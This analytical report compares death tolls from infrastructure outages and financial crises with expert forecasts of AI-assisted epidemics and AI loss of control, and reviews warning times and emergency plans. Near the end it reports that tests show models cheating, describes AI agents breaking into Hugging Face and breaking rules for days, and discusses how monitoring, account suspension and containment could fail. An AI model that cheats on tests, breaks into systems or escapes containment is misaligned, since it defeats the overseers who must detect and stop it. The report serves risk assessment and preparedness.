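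Two studies looked for deaths that officials had missed. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with an interval from 35 fewer deaths than normal to 330 more. Eleven other three-day periods in its comparison data had larger excesses without a blackout. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used a more careful model and estimated 167, with an interval from 28 to 300. It found no clear effect in Portugal.

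Konstantinoudis and Riou describe the increase in Spain as 2.4%. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly 3,500 deaths that García-García and colleagues expected over the same three days, because 167 additional deaths would be an increase of nearly 5%.

The people who died may not have lost many years of life. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess of deaths in Spain over the full week, perhaps because the blackout mainly killed very frail people who would otherwise have died a few days later. The studies are decent evidence that ten hours without power in mild weather kills at most a few hundred people in a country of nearly 50 million, but weak evidence for any particular number.

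Other blackouts have had larger effects for their size. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research that found an 11% rise in deaths over three days after a typhoon cut Tokyo's power in 2019, and a 25% rise in non-accidental deaths during the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. Smaller power cuts in New York raised deaths by 2% to 6%.

None of these outages lasted more than a few days for most people. The nearest example of a long one is Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017, where large areas had no power for months. The official count was 64 deaths until the authorities accepted a George Washington University estimate of 2,975 excess deaths between September 2017 and February 2018. Deaths in that period were roughly a fifth higher than normal for the island of about 3.3 million people. The storm also destroyed homes and roads, so the power failure can't account for all of the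 excess deaths.

### Do financial crises kill people?

Blackouts are a poor guide to what would happen if banks or markets failed but the power stayed on. The 2008 financial crisis is a more natural comparison, but researchers disagree about its effect on deaths.

In 2014 Aaron Reeves, Martin McKee and David Stuckler estimated that the Great Recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America. In 2016 Mahiben Maruthappu and colleagues associated it with about 260,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But Amy Finkelstein and colleagues compared harder-hit parts of the United States with others and found that the recession had reduced the overall death rate by about 2.3%, apparently in part because a weaker economy produced less air pollution.

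Suicides can rise while total deaths fall, because suicide is a small share of all deaths, so those two findings don't conflict. The cancer estimate is harder to reconcile with the American finding that deaths fell. It is based on a correlation between changes in unemployment and cancer deaths across many countries, and other changes could have affected both. Comparing places within one country removes more of those influences, so the American finding seems to be the stronger evidence for the United States.

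It may not hold for poor countries, where a fall in income can mean less food. Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady estimated that the crisis led to 28,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009. They projected this figure from the past relationship between national income and infant survival rather than counting deaths. If the estimate is roughly right, a financial crash can kill tens of thousands of people far from where it began.

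However, these studies measure what happens when people become poorer over several years, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a payment system stops working and people with money in the bank can't buy food. In 2008 many people lost jobs, homes and savings, but cards and cash machines mostly kept working and shops stayed stocked.

### How long an outage would have to last

The death toll from an outage depends heavily on how long it lasts. In a country of 100 million people with a normal death rate of 1% a year, a million people die each year, or about 2,740 a day. An outage that raised deaths by 10% would kill an extra 274 people a day and take about ten years to kill a million. An outage that doubled deaths would take one year.

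| Increase in deaths | Time to 100,000 extra deaths | Time to 1 million extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (about the Spanish estimate) | 2 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 10 years |
| 25% (the 2003 US blackout) | 5 months | 4 years |
| 100% | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 1,000% | 4 days | 5 weeks |

The increases measured in real outages are all in the top half of this table. For comparison, *Lessons learned and lessons missed* estimated that deaths rose by 15% across 40 industrialised countries in the first year of COVID-19. An outage that raised deaths by the same percentage would take nearly seven years to kill a million people in the imaginary country.

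The Optus case gives a very rough estimate of how many people would die if all emergency calls failed. If about 454 calls failed and two people died as a result, one person died for every 227 failed calls. Suppose people in the imaginary country make 100,000 emergency calls a day and all of them fail. At the Optus rate, about 440 more people would die each day, raising daily deaths by 16%. This estimate rests on only two deaths, so chance alone could put the true increase anywhere from about 2% to 58%. People would also adapt after the first day, for instance by driving patients to hospital themselves.

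So a failure of phones alone would probably have to last for years to kill a million people in one country. A failure of payments alone seems even less likely to kill that many. When a bank's computers fail, the farms, lorries and water pumps are still there, and a government could order shops to hand out food on credit. An outage would have to cut people off from water, food, heating or essential medicine for weeks or months to cause the death tolls in the bottom rows of the table. AI agents that disabled banks or phone networks would therefore cause mass casualties mainly by disrupting these essential supplies.

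An outage's death toll also depends on how many people it affects. WHO estimates that about 61 million people died worldwide in 2023. An outage that raised deaths by 10% everywhere would kill a million people in two months, but it would take more than three and a half years to match COVID-19's 22.1 million deaths. The forecasting tournament's threshold is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Nothing like a normal outage could reach it, because total deaths worldwide would have to run at about 3.6 times their usual rate for all five years.

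### Could failures compound?

The calculation assumes that an outage raises deaths by the same percentage every day, which may be badly wrong for a long outage. Hospitals have backup generators but need fuel deliveries to keep them running, and households can live on stored food for a while. Once those reserves run out, the death rate could climb quickly.

Suppose the increase in deaths in the imaginary country starts at 10% but doubles every two weeks. The extra deaths then reach a million in about three and a half months rather than ten years. By then, almost 50,000 more people than normal would be dying every day, which implies something like widespread thirst or famine. The doubling time is invented, and nobody has the data to choose a realistic one.

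Some evidence suggests that failures make one another worse. In Texas, hospitals short of power and water admitted patients more slowly, so ambulance crews had to wait with them and couldn't answer new calls. Dialysis patients whose clinics had closed called ambulances too. Houston would normally have had help from other Texas cities, but they were struggling with the same problems, and the head of the region's emergency council told BuzzFeed News that no one was coming.

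One fault can also reach several services at once. An outage at the phone company Telstra caused errors in 604 emergency calls, disrupted passenger trains and affected payment terminals at as many as 80,000 businesses, according to *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction*, a page by the Nationals, an Australian political party. The page attacks the government, but it cites Telstra's own evidence to a Senate inquiry for the scale of the phone failure.

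The strongest reason to doubt low estimates is that no modern society has gone through a long outage of nearly everything. But almost no evidence supports the most alarming figure, that 90% of Americans might die within a year of losing the power grid. That figure goes back to a 2008 congressional hearing, where a congressman described a novel with that death toll and the chair of a commission on electromagnetic attacks replied that it was in the correct range.

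Puerto Rico is better evidence, and it suggests that far fewer people than that would die during months without reliable power. Deaths there rose about a fifth above normal, and at that rate the imaginary country would take around five years to lose a million people. But ships and planes kept bringing Puerto Rico fuel, food and engineers from unaffected places. Much less help would be available if the failure covered a whole continent, and millions of deaths seem possible if repairs took many months.

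## How likely do experts think each pathway is?

Experts in biology and biosecurity put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at about 0.3% a year, and thought more capable AI could raise it to 1.5%. No published survey seems to cover the equivalent risk from AI agents that disable payments or communications. The closest estimates cover misalignment in general or human extinction, and those for extinction range from 0.38% by 2100 to more than 10% within a decade.

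### A human-caused epidemic

The epidemic figures come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts, and 22 generalists with excellent records in forecasting competitions, how likely such an epidemic would be in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%. When asked to suppose that by early 2026 AI could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert answered 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers.

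The chance of an event within five years is one minus the chance of getting through all five years without it. A yearly chance of 0.3% therefore becomes 1 − 0.997⁵, or about 1.5%, over five years, and a yearly chance of 1.5% becomes 1 − 0.985⁵, or about 7.3%. The 1.5% figure is easy to misquote because it is both the five-year version of the low estimate and the one-year version of the high one. Both conversions assume that the risk stays the same every year, although the experts gave a figure only for 2028 and AI is improving quickly.

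Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025, according to the institute's summary of the study. If the forecasts are taken literally, the median expert's forecast for 2028 should therefore be 1.5% rather than 0.3%.

A newer survey casts doubt on that reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The survey began after o3 had met the earlier condition, yet the median answer was again 0.3%.

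Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing that AI had made no measurable difference to novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. The median forecast fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

These were different people from the first panel, and some may not have heard about o3's score. But a high test score also seems likely to sound more alarming as a hypothetical than it does once it has happened and no epidemic has followed. The 1.5% was a forecast about a hypothetical score, and when a model achieved such a score, similar people did not raise their estimates to match. The figure therefore probably deserves less weight than it usually gets.

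Forecasters would revise their estimates more in response to laboratory results. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%. If half of all participants succeeded at the core tasks, it would rise to 1.3%. But the respondents' median prediction was that only 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

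None of these baselines is an estimate of AI-assisted attacks. Parry and colleagues' human-caused category includes accidental laboratory releases and attacks carried out without AI. AI's contribution is the difference between the baseline and the higher figure, such as the 1.2 percentage points between 0.3% and 1.5%.

### Lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) looked at a narrower danger, in which one to five people, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He estimated the yearly chance at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers with their plans. He estimated that expected deaths (the probability of an event multiplied by the average number of deaths if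 it happens) would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The model starts with the number of people at each level of education. It multiplies that number by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the share of attacks that would grow into an epidemic, and the number of deaths per epidemic.

In this model, AI raises the number of people able to carry out an attack from about 89,000 to about 981,000, but hardly any of them would want to. Righetti assumes that one attack in five succeeds, so the rise in yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.0% corresponds to a rise from about one attack every 130 years to one every 20 years. The risk rises only about sevenfold, while the number of able people rises elevenfold, because he assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are several times more likely to try than the people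 AI would newly enable.

Dividing the 12,000 extra deaths by the extra 0.85 percentage points of probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, but Righetti's table of assumptions lists 2.5 million. At a 1.0% risk, that would mean 25,000 expected deaths a year, not 14,000. His headline figures are probably medians from many simulated runs of the model. A few runs with very high death tolls can raise the average a lot while barely changing the median. Expected deaths are an average by definition, so 14,000 is probably too low even on his own assumptions.

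The uncertainty is much larger than this discrepancy. Righetti's 90% range is 0.15% to 13% for the 1.0% figure and 1,200 to 305,000 a year for expected deaths. If AI also helped attackers identify new viruses, his central estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower medians, with the yearly risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000.

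These biological estimates are all close to one another, but they come from a small circle of people who know each other's numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached it independently. Righetti co-wrote the institute's 2025 study, and the institute helped him run his survey of reviewers. Bridget Williams worked on both the 2025 study and the newer survey.

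### Misalignment and extinction

The broadest recent survey covers both misuse and misalignment. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew well. The points an expert gave the top level are their estimate of the percentage chance of a catastrophe (over a million deaths, or comparable financial or intangible harm) by late 2030. Experts did this first assuming that the world carries on as it is, and then assuming that governments and companies take "pragmatic" measures.

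| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The 17% is the 9% plus the eight-point reduction that the paper reports. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. The 95% intervals for the top two risks, 16.9% to 26.4% and 15.1% to 27.5%, overlap almost completely, so the survey doesn't establish which ranks higher. The intervals show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they would be just as narrow if all the experts shared the same mistake.

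No category in the survey covers only biology. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes malware, autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons, and one expert defended a high rating for dangerous capabilities by pointing to drones in the war in Ukraine. Experts also had different scenarios in mind for misalignment. One thought of agents that attack critical infrastructure, while another described an AI system that runs laboratory experiments and accidentally creates a virus, a scenario that would count as a pandemic. A separate category, multi-agent risks, covers agents that set off one another's failures, as in a market crash. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding the percentages together, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

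The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a more direct comparison because it used the same two outcomes for engineered diseases and for AI: human extinction, and the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Williams reports the disease forecasts in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and dig.watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes the AI forecasts from *The Economist*.

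| Chance by 2100 | Engineered pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 3% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, experts | 1% | 3% |

The estimates for AI are higher in every row, but this doesn't show that loss of control is the more likely pathway. Forecasters counted AI-made biological weapons under AI, so the columns overlap. The two columns also come from different experts, and only seven biological experts completed the final survey. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the forecasters had hardly used the technology whose risks they were estimating.

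The tournament also shows how much rare, extreme events matter to expected deaths. A 0.8% chance of at least 800 million deaths comes to at least 6.4 million expected deaths by 2100, or roughly 80,000 a year. That is more than five times Righetti's higher figure, even though the superforecasters were not alarmist. His model leaves out states and large groups, and its range for deaths in one epidemic stops at 10 million.

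The philosopher Toby Ord gave two of the best-known individual estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values. An existential catastrophe means extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, so it could include people surviving but never regaining control. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, about 3.3%, is more than three times the tournament experts' estimate and nearly 300 times the superforecasters'.

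A 2023 scenario model estimated that, if developers build human-level AI by 2070, there is a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance through other AI disasters, such as pandemics or nuclear war that AI makes worse. When the model included catastrophes from which humanity could recover, the figures rose to 9.1% and 16.9%. Misuse and the other causes were therefore almost twice as likely as loss of control to produce a catastrophe, and the existential risks were similar only because the modellers thought loss of control was harder to recover from. The inputs were mostly the modellers' own guesses, but the model shows why people who agree on every estimate could still have different priorities, depending on whether they worry more about mass deaths or extinction.

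Statements by AI researchers in 2026 are much more alarming than most of the surveys. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, or about 1% a year. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread over the 78 years to 2100, is about 0.005% a year, roughly 200 times lower. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction. Dario Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which does not necessarily involve deaths.

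Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, gave no percentage. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and wrote that "most people could die" if that happened. His forecast can't be compared with Hubinger's 10% without estimates of how likely developers are to build superintelligence and how likely alignment is to improve first.

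Axios also explains that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Hubinger's figure is probably best read that way, as a sign that he takes extinction seriously and has no good reason to rule it out. It would be a mistake to use it in calculations as one might use a rate of engine failures.

### Why the percentages don't line up

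The survey estimates for a catastrophe, 17% over five years from misalignment and 1.5% from a human-caused epidemic, are not directly comparable for several reasons. The most important is that a $100 billion loss with no deaths counts towards the misalignment estimate but not the epidemic estimate.

Which pathway looks more likely to kill people depends on how much of the experts' 17% came from scenarios involving deaths rather than other harms, which the survey did not measure. If a tenth of it came from scenarios with over a million deaths, the chance of such an event would be 1.7%, about the same as the five-year figure for epidemics. If half did, the chance would be 8.5%, higher than even the epidemic estimate that assumes capable AI. Even if the fraction were known, the two estimates would still use death thresholds that differ tenfold.

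The surveys also use different averages, with Saeri and colleagues reporting means and the biological studies reporting medians. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 4.3%. Real answers are about this lopsided. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as much. The mean of all the answers would almost certainly be well above the median of 0.3%.

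The survey format may also have affected the estimates. People who have to divide points among several boxes tend to put a few in each, whatever the subject. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups. It's hard to believe that each of these has a 5% chance of killing a million people or doing comparable damage by 2030. Some of the 17% for misalignment may come from the same habit of spreading points.

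Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are specialists in AI risk with no track record as forecasters, that some nominated themselves, and that people may be most worried about the risks they study. They describe their results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which still allows a tenfold difference. They note that participants in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. Most of the gap between those estimates and the ones from Saeri and colleagues' experts is probably because the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 times as many deaths as theirs.

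### What mitigations do to the estimates

The biological experts thought safeguards would remove most of the risk added by AI. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, their median estimate of the risk in 2028 was 1.25%, up from a baseline of 0.3%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept the strongest models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check customers and orders. The safeguards therefore removed nearly nine-tenths of the estimated increase. At those annual rates, the risk over five years would be about 6.1% without the safeguards and 2.0% with them.

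One condition of that forecast is that frontier models stay closed, but open-weight models are only months behind. The forecast also measures what experts believe about safeguards, and nobody has tested the full set of safeguards against a real attacker.

Experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, from weapons and from misalignment by between 43% and 47%. It would be surprising if the same policies worked equally well against such different problems. The survey named no policies, and described the scenario only as one in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". This brevity was deliberate, but it let each expert imagine different measures, and many may simply have cut their estimates by about half.

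Some of the experts' written comments on misalignment are more pessimistic than the average. One thought that pragmatic measures would reduce the risk relatively little, and another complained that the field has no unified theory of how AI systems acquire goals. So the fall from 17% to 9% is weak evidence that anyone knows how to halve the risk. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is somewhat better evidence, because the experts were judging the same named measures.

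### How far to trust the forecasters

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the 2022 tournament "the gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes because many people took part, half of them had proven forecasting records, and they debated with experts before giving their final answers. These are advantages over a single researcher's guess, but superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. Williams accepts that nobody yet knows whether their skill carries over to questions about 2100.

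The laboratory trial was a rare chance to check experts' forecasts against results. Superforecasters predicted that 8% of novices would complete the core tasks with only the internet and 16% with AI. Virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The actual figures were 6.6% with only the internet and 5.2% with AI. The virologists knew the most about the work but were the least accurate, although there were only 17 of them and the difference could be due to chance. The 15 most accurate respondents, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, also thought an outbreak slightly less likely, with a median estimate of 0.18% before they saw the results and 0.10% afterwards.

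Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI's abilities in biology. They predicted that AI would match top virologists on a written test at least five years later than it did, and they then expected far too much of it in a laboratory. Underestimating the gap between answering questions about biology and doing biology could explain both errors. Correcting for only one error could easily make the overall estimate worse.

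Some of the tournament's answers also appear inconsistent. The median biological expert expected no biological weapon to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet gave a 3% chance that an engineered disease would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Both answers could hold if the disease escaped by accident or was used in an attack after 2050. Williams suggests that the experts may instead not have considered the questions together, or may have had in mind a route that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a disease by itself.

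Very small probabilities are a particular problem because people have little practice distinguishing one in a thousand from one in a million. In comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a post about the tournament's results, readers discussed estimates that differed by a factor of a million, apparently depending on whether people answered in percentages or odds. One commenter expected experts, and especially superforecasters, to be less affected. Another replied that even a much smaller shift would greatly change estimates of risk. Researchers have done very little work on forecasts of such small probabilities.

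Specialists and superforecasters agree more about AI and biology than about AI and extinction. The institute's chief executive wrote in *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, a forum exchange about forecasting, that the two groups tend to be "relatively aligned" on biological and cyber risks from AI. This is probably partly because an epidemic in 2028 is a well-defined event within a few years, and people with different views of the far future can still agree about it.

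Many sceptics reject such estimates altogether. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the security researcher who dismissed the companies' worst-case scenarios as "sci-fi", told the Associated Press that arguments for AI doomsday "just don't really hold water". According to ABC News, he thinks these arguments appeal to AI companies partly because they help recruit a certain kind of person. Critics of Hubinger's statement also noted that it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion.

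The point about motives is a fair reason to discount what employees of AI companies say, but it applies less to the superforecasters, who had no company to promote and still rated AI as more dangerous than engineered disease. Guerrero-Saade's complaint about the arguments themselves is more serious, because Hubinger gave the 10% figure without a sequence of events that others could check. A few of Saeri and colleagues' experts likewise thought that current systems have no goals of their own. But Guerrero-Saade did not give a number, and "sci-fi" could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a large part of humanity would still be a good reason for precautions.

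Biological forecasts also have sceptics, including many participants in the tournament, who questioned why anyone would choose a weapon that is hard to make and impossible to aim. One struggled to see why a state would bother when it has "bullets, poisons, nukes, and so on". This is a strong argument about states, which want to defeat a particular enemy, but it is much weaker for the people Righetti's model covers, such as a person or cult that wants to kill indiscriminately.

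### Why pandemic risk is easier to estimate

Researchers can break a deliberate pandemic into stages and find some evidence for most of them. This evidence includes counts of university graduates, police records of how often people attempt mass murder, trials of who can do laboratory work, and histories of how past diseases spread and killed. For a natural disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, the tournament's teams mostly used base rates (estimates of how often something has happened in the past) between 0.1% and 0.5% a year.

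The base rate for human-caused epidemics is much less certain. No biological attack since 1945 has killed close to 100,000 people. The chance of seeing no such attack in 80 years would be about 89% if the true risk were 0.15% a year, about 30% if it were 1.5%, and about 5% if it were 3.7%. The record therefore favours 0.15% over 1.5%, but is far from ruling out the higher figure.

Accidents make the baseline harder to estimate. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from nature or from a laboratory. If it came from a laboratory, there has been at least one human-caused epidemic in 80 years, or about 1.25% a year, which is four times the experts' baseline. If it didn't, the count could be zero. Some tournament forecasters wanted to include suspected leaks and near misses, while others wanted to include only confirmed cases.

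For loss of control, researchers can list the conditions (capability, a tendency to misuse it, and opportunity) but have no comparable numbers for them. Tests show how often models cheat, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that a large group of agents can break the rules for days. Nobody knows how many such incidents to expect before one shuts down a country's payments, or whether one ever would. Ordinary outages are common enough to count, but AI agents have not caused any with mass deaths, so researchers have no past case to base an estimate on.

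Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that missing data is only part of the difficulty. Regulators assessing a new medicine know what liver damage is and only need to find out how often the medicine causes it. But frontier AI could cause kinds of disaster that nobody has thought of, and no one can assign a probability to an event they have not imagined. The paper also warns against assuming that the worst disaster on record is the worst that can happen.

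As a remedy, it proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and another, such as insurers, estimate their likelihood and cost. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive attack on Atlanta. Insurers could do the same for a scenario involving AI agents in a payment network, and critics could examine the resulting estimate step by step. The method would still miss any scenario the writers didn't think of.

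Carpenter and colleagues also use AI-assisted biological weapons as an example of the problem, so it applies to both pathways, but more to loss of control. People know what an epidemic does, even if they can't say what a disease designed with AI would be like. They have much less idea what a large-scale loss of control would look like.

This should make people more confident in the pandemic estimates, but only modestly. Righetti's own range for the higher risk spans a factor of about 85. A model with stages helps because anyone who disagrees with it can say which number they would change, and an experiment can sometimes settle the disagreement. Parry and colleagues' respondents moved much closer together in their estimates of outbreak risk after seeing the trial results and one another's forecasts.

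The lack of a base rate for loss of control widens the range of plausible estimates in both directions, so it is no reason to think loss of control is less likely. Without one, Hubinger and the superforecasters can differ by a factor of 200, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

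## How much warning would there be, and could the harm be stopped?

The first clear warning of an outbreak comes only when people are already ill, and stopping it can take months or years. AI agents could disable a payment system within minutes, but engineers can usually restore such services, and an outage would kill large numbers of people only if it lasted. Governments have decades of practice responding to disease but very little responding to AI systems.

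### From the first cases to the first vaccines

COVID-19 shows how far a response can lag behind the spread of a disease. The earliest known patients fell ill in the first half of December 2019, but the virus's genes suggest it had been spreading since around November. On December 31, China told WHO about 44 patients in Wuhan with pneumonia of unknown cause, 11 of them severely ill, according to Medical Xpress' *Timeline of WHO's role in the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). WHO's monitoring system also picked up a media report about the cluster.

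| Date | Event | Days since China's report |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | China reports the cluster to WHO | 0 |
| January 21, 2020 | WHO says the virus is passing between people | 21 |
| January 30, 2020 | WHO declares an international emergency | 30 |
| March 11, 2020 | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 71 |
| March 16, 2020 | First volunteer receives an experimental vaccine | 76 |
| December 8, 2020 | Britain begins vaccinating the public with a vaccine that has passed a large trial | 343 |

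WHO's emergency committee had already met on January 22 and 23, but its members could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. When they agreed a week later that it was, there were about 7,800 confirmed cases. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that 82 of them were in 18 countries outside China. Going from 44 cases to 7,800 in 30 days means doubling about every four days, although some of the increase came from testing people who were already infected. At that rate, an alarm 12 days earlier would have come when there were an eighth as many cases.

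An earlier alarm about Covid-19 might not have helped much, because many governments did little in response to the one they got. An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO's member states called February 2020 a lost month. Eighty-one countries had still reported no cases on March 11, according to *From outbreak to pandemic*, so they had some time left to prepare.

Scientists designed the COVID-19 vaccines quickly, and most of the delay came from large trials and building up production. The deadliest year of the pandemic was 2021, when vaccination had begun but much of the world was still waiting for doses.

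A new disease doesn't always become a pandemic. In 2003, health workers stopped SARS within months by finding and isolating patients, without any vaccine. About 8,100 people caught it and 774 died. People with COVID-19, a related disease, were much harder to find in time.

### Surveillance and the 100-day target

After COVID-19, governments and drug companies adopted the 100 Days Mission, a goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of an international emergency. In 2020 the deadline would have been May 9, when countries had reported fewer than 300,000 deaths. By the time Britain began vaccinating the public, they had reported about 1.5 million. A faster vaccine would not have prevented all the deaths in between, because factories would still have needed time to make billions of doses.

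The 100-day target is not yet achievable in many areas, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). The United States, Britain, Germany and France all cut their funding for international health and research in 2025, and the US closed programmes that were developing vaccines and antiviral drugs. The Secretariat concluded that outbreaks that year had exposed limited early detection and poor coordination. Bird flu in American cattle, for instance, revealed weaknesses in monitoring for diseases that pass from animals to people. Countries adopted a WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but in January 2026 they were still negotiating how to share samples of dangerous microbes and the benefits of research on them.

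An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine, tested the 100-day aim in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2026. WHO declared an emergency 12 days after receiving the first reports, compared with 138 days in the West African epidemic of 2014, according to *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026). Lurie and Kelland work for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Researchers gave the first volunteers experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in West Africa.

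This is progress on Ebola, but it is no faster than the 76 days that COVID-19 vaccines took to reach the same stage. No vaccine had been approved 100 days into the emergency. Lurie and Kelland also warned that local surveillance and contact tracing were too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout, so a finished vaccine might not have reached the right people. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths by September 13.

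A wealthy city with good hospitals would probably notice an unusual disease sooner. But a disease that spread as fast as early COVID-19 would allow much less time than Ebola does. If nobody slowed it down, cases could double 20 times in 80 days, turning one case into about a million.

### Minutes, weeks and years

The warning that people would get of a loss of control depends on how fast the failure happens.

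Markets can fail within seconds, so their defences are automatic. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes. They stop it again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. Trading stopped under these rules four times in March 2020. The halts give people time to think, as a five-second pause did in the Flash Crash of 2010.

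Halts of this kind are triggered by price moves, so they may not stop a program that is misbehaving without moving the whole market. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading opened, but nobody had acted on them. One attempt to fix the problem made it worse. The market as a whole barely moved, so the market-wide halt was not triggered. Knight could have switched the software off at any time, but its staff could not work out what was wrong fast enough.

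When an incident unfolds over hours or weeks, people have more chances to step in. An agent needs a model, a computer to run on and usually an account on whatever system it is using. The model's provider can log its requests, the computer's owner can notice unusual activity or a large bill, and the system's operator can suspend the account. Hugging Face did the last of these in July 2026, locking out OpenAI's agents two days after they broke in. OpenAI could have stopped all of them at once, but it did not yet know about the attack. These controls help only if whoever notices the problem can quickly reach someone able to stop the agent.

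Dependence on AI may grow over the years without any warning. Suppose a bank has 200 employees who can process payments without AI, needs 100 of them to keep running in an emergency, and loses 10% a year without replacing them. It falls below 100 in the seventh year, probably without anyone noticing, because the AI is working well. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”*, the most dangerous scenario is losing control too gradually to notice in time. That may be true of human control in general, but a bank could easily detect its own dependence by trying to run for a day without its AI agents.

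### What the emergency plans lack

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (July 2025), RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues examined how ready governments and AI companies were for a loss of control. They found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to one or which warning signs to watch for. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. There was no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response, and containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

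Some of these gaps have begun to close. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposed a scale of warning levels. Level 2 covers isolated cases of odd behaviour in products in use. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale, and an official choosing a level that week could have argued for several. The attack did measurable harm, which points to level 4, but it began in a test rather than a product.

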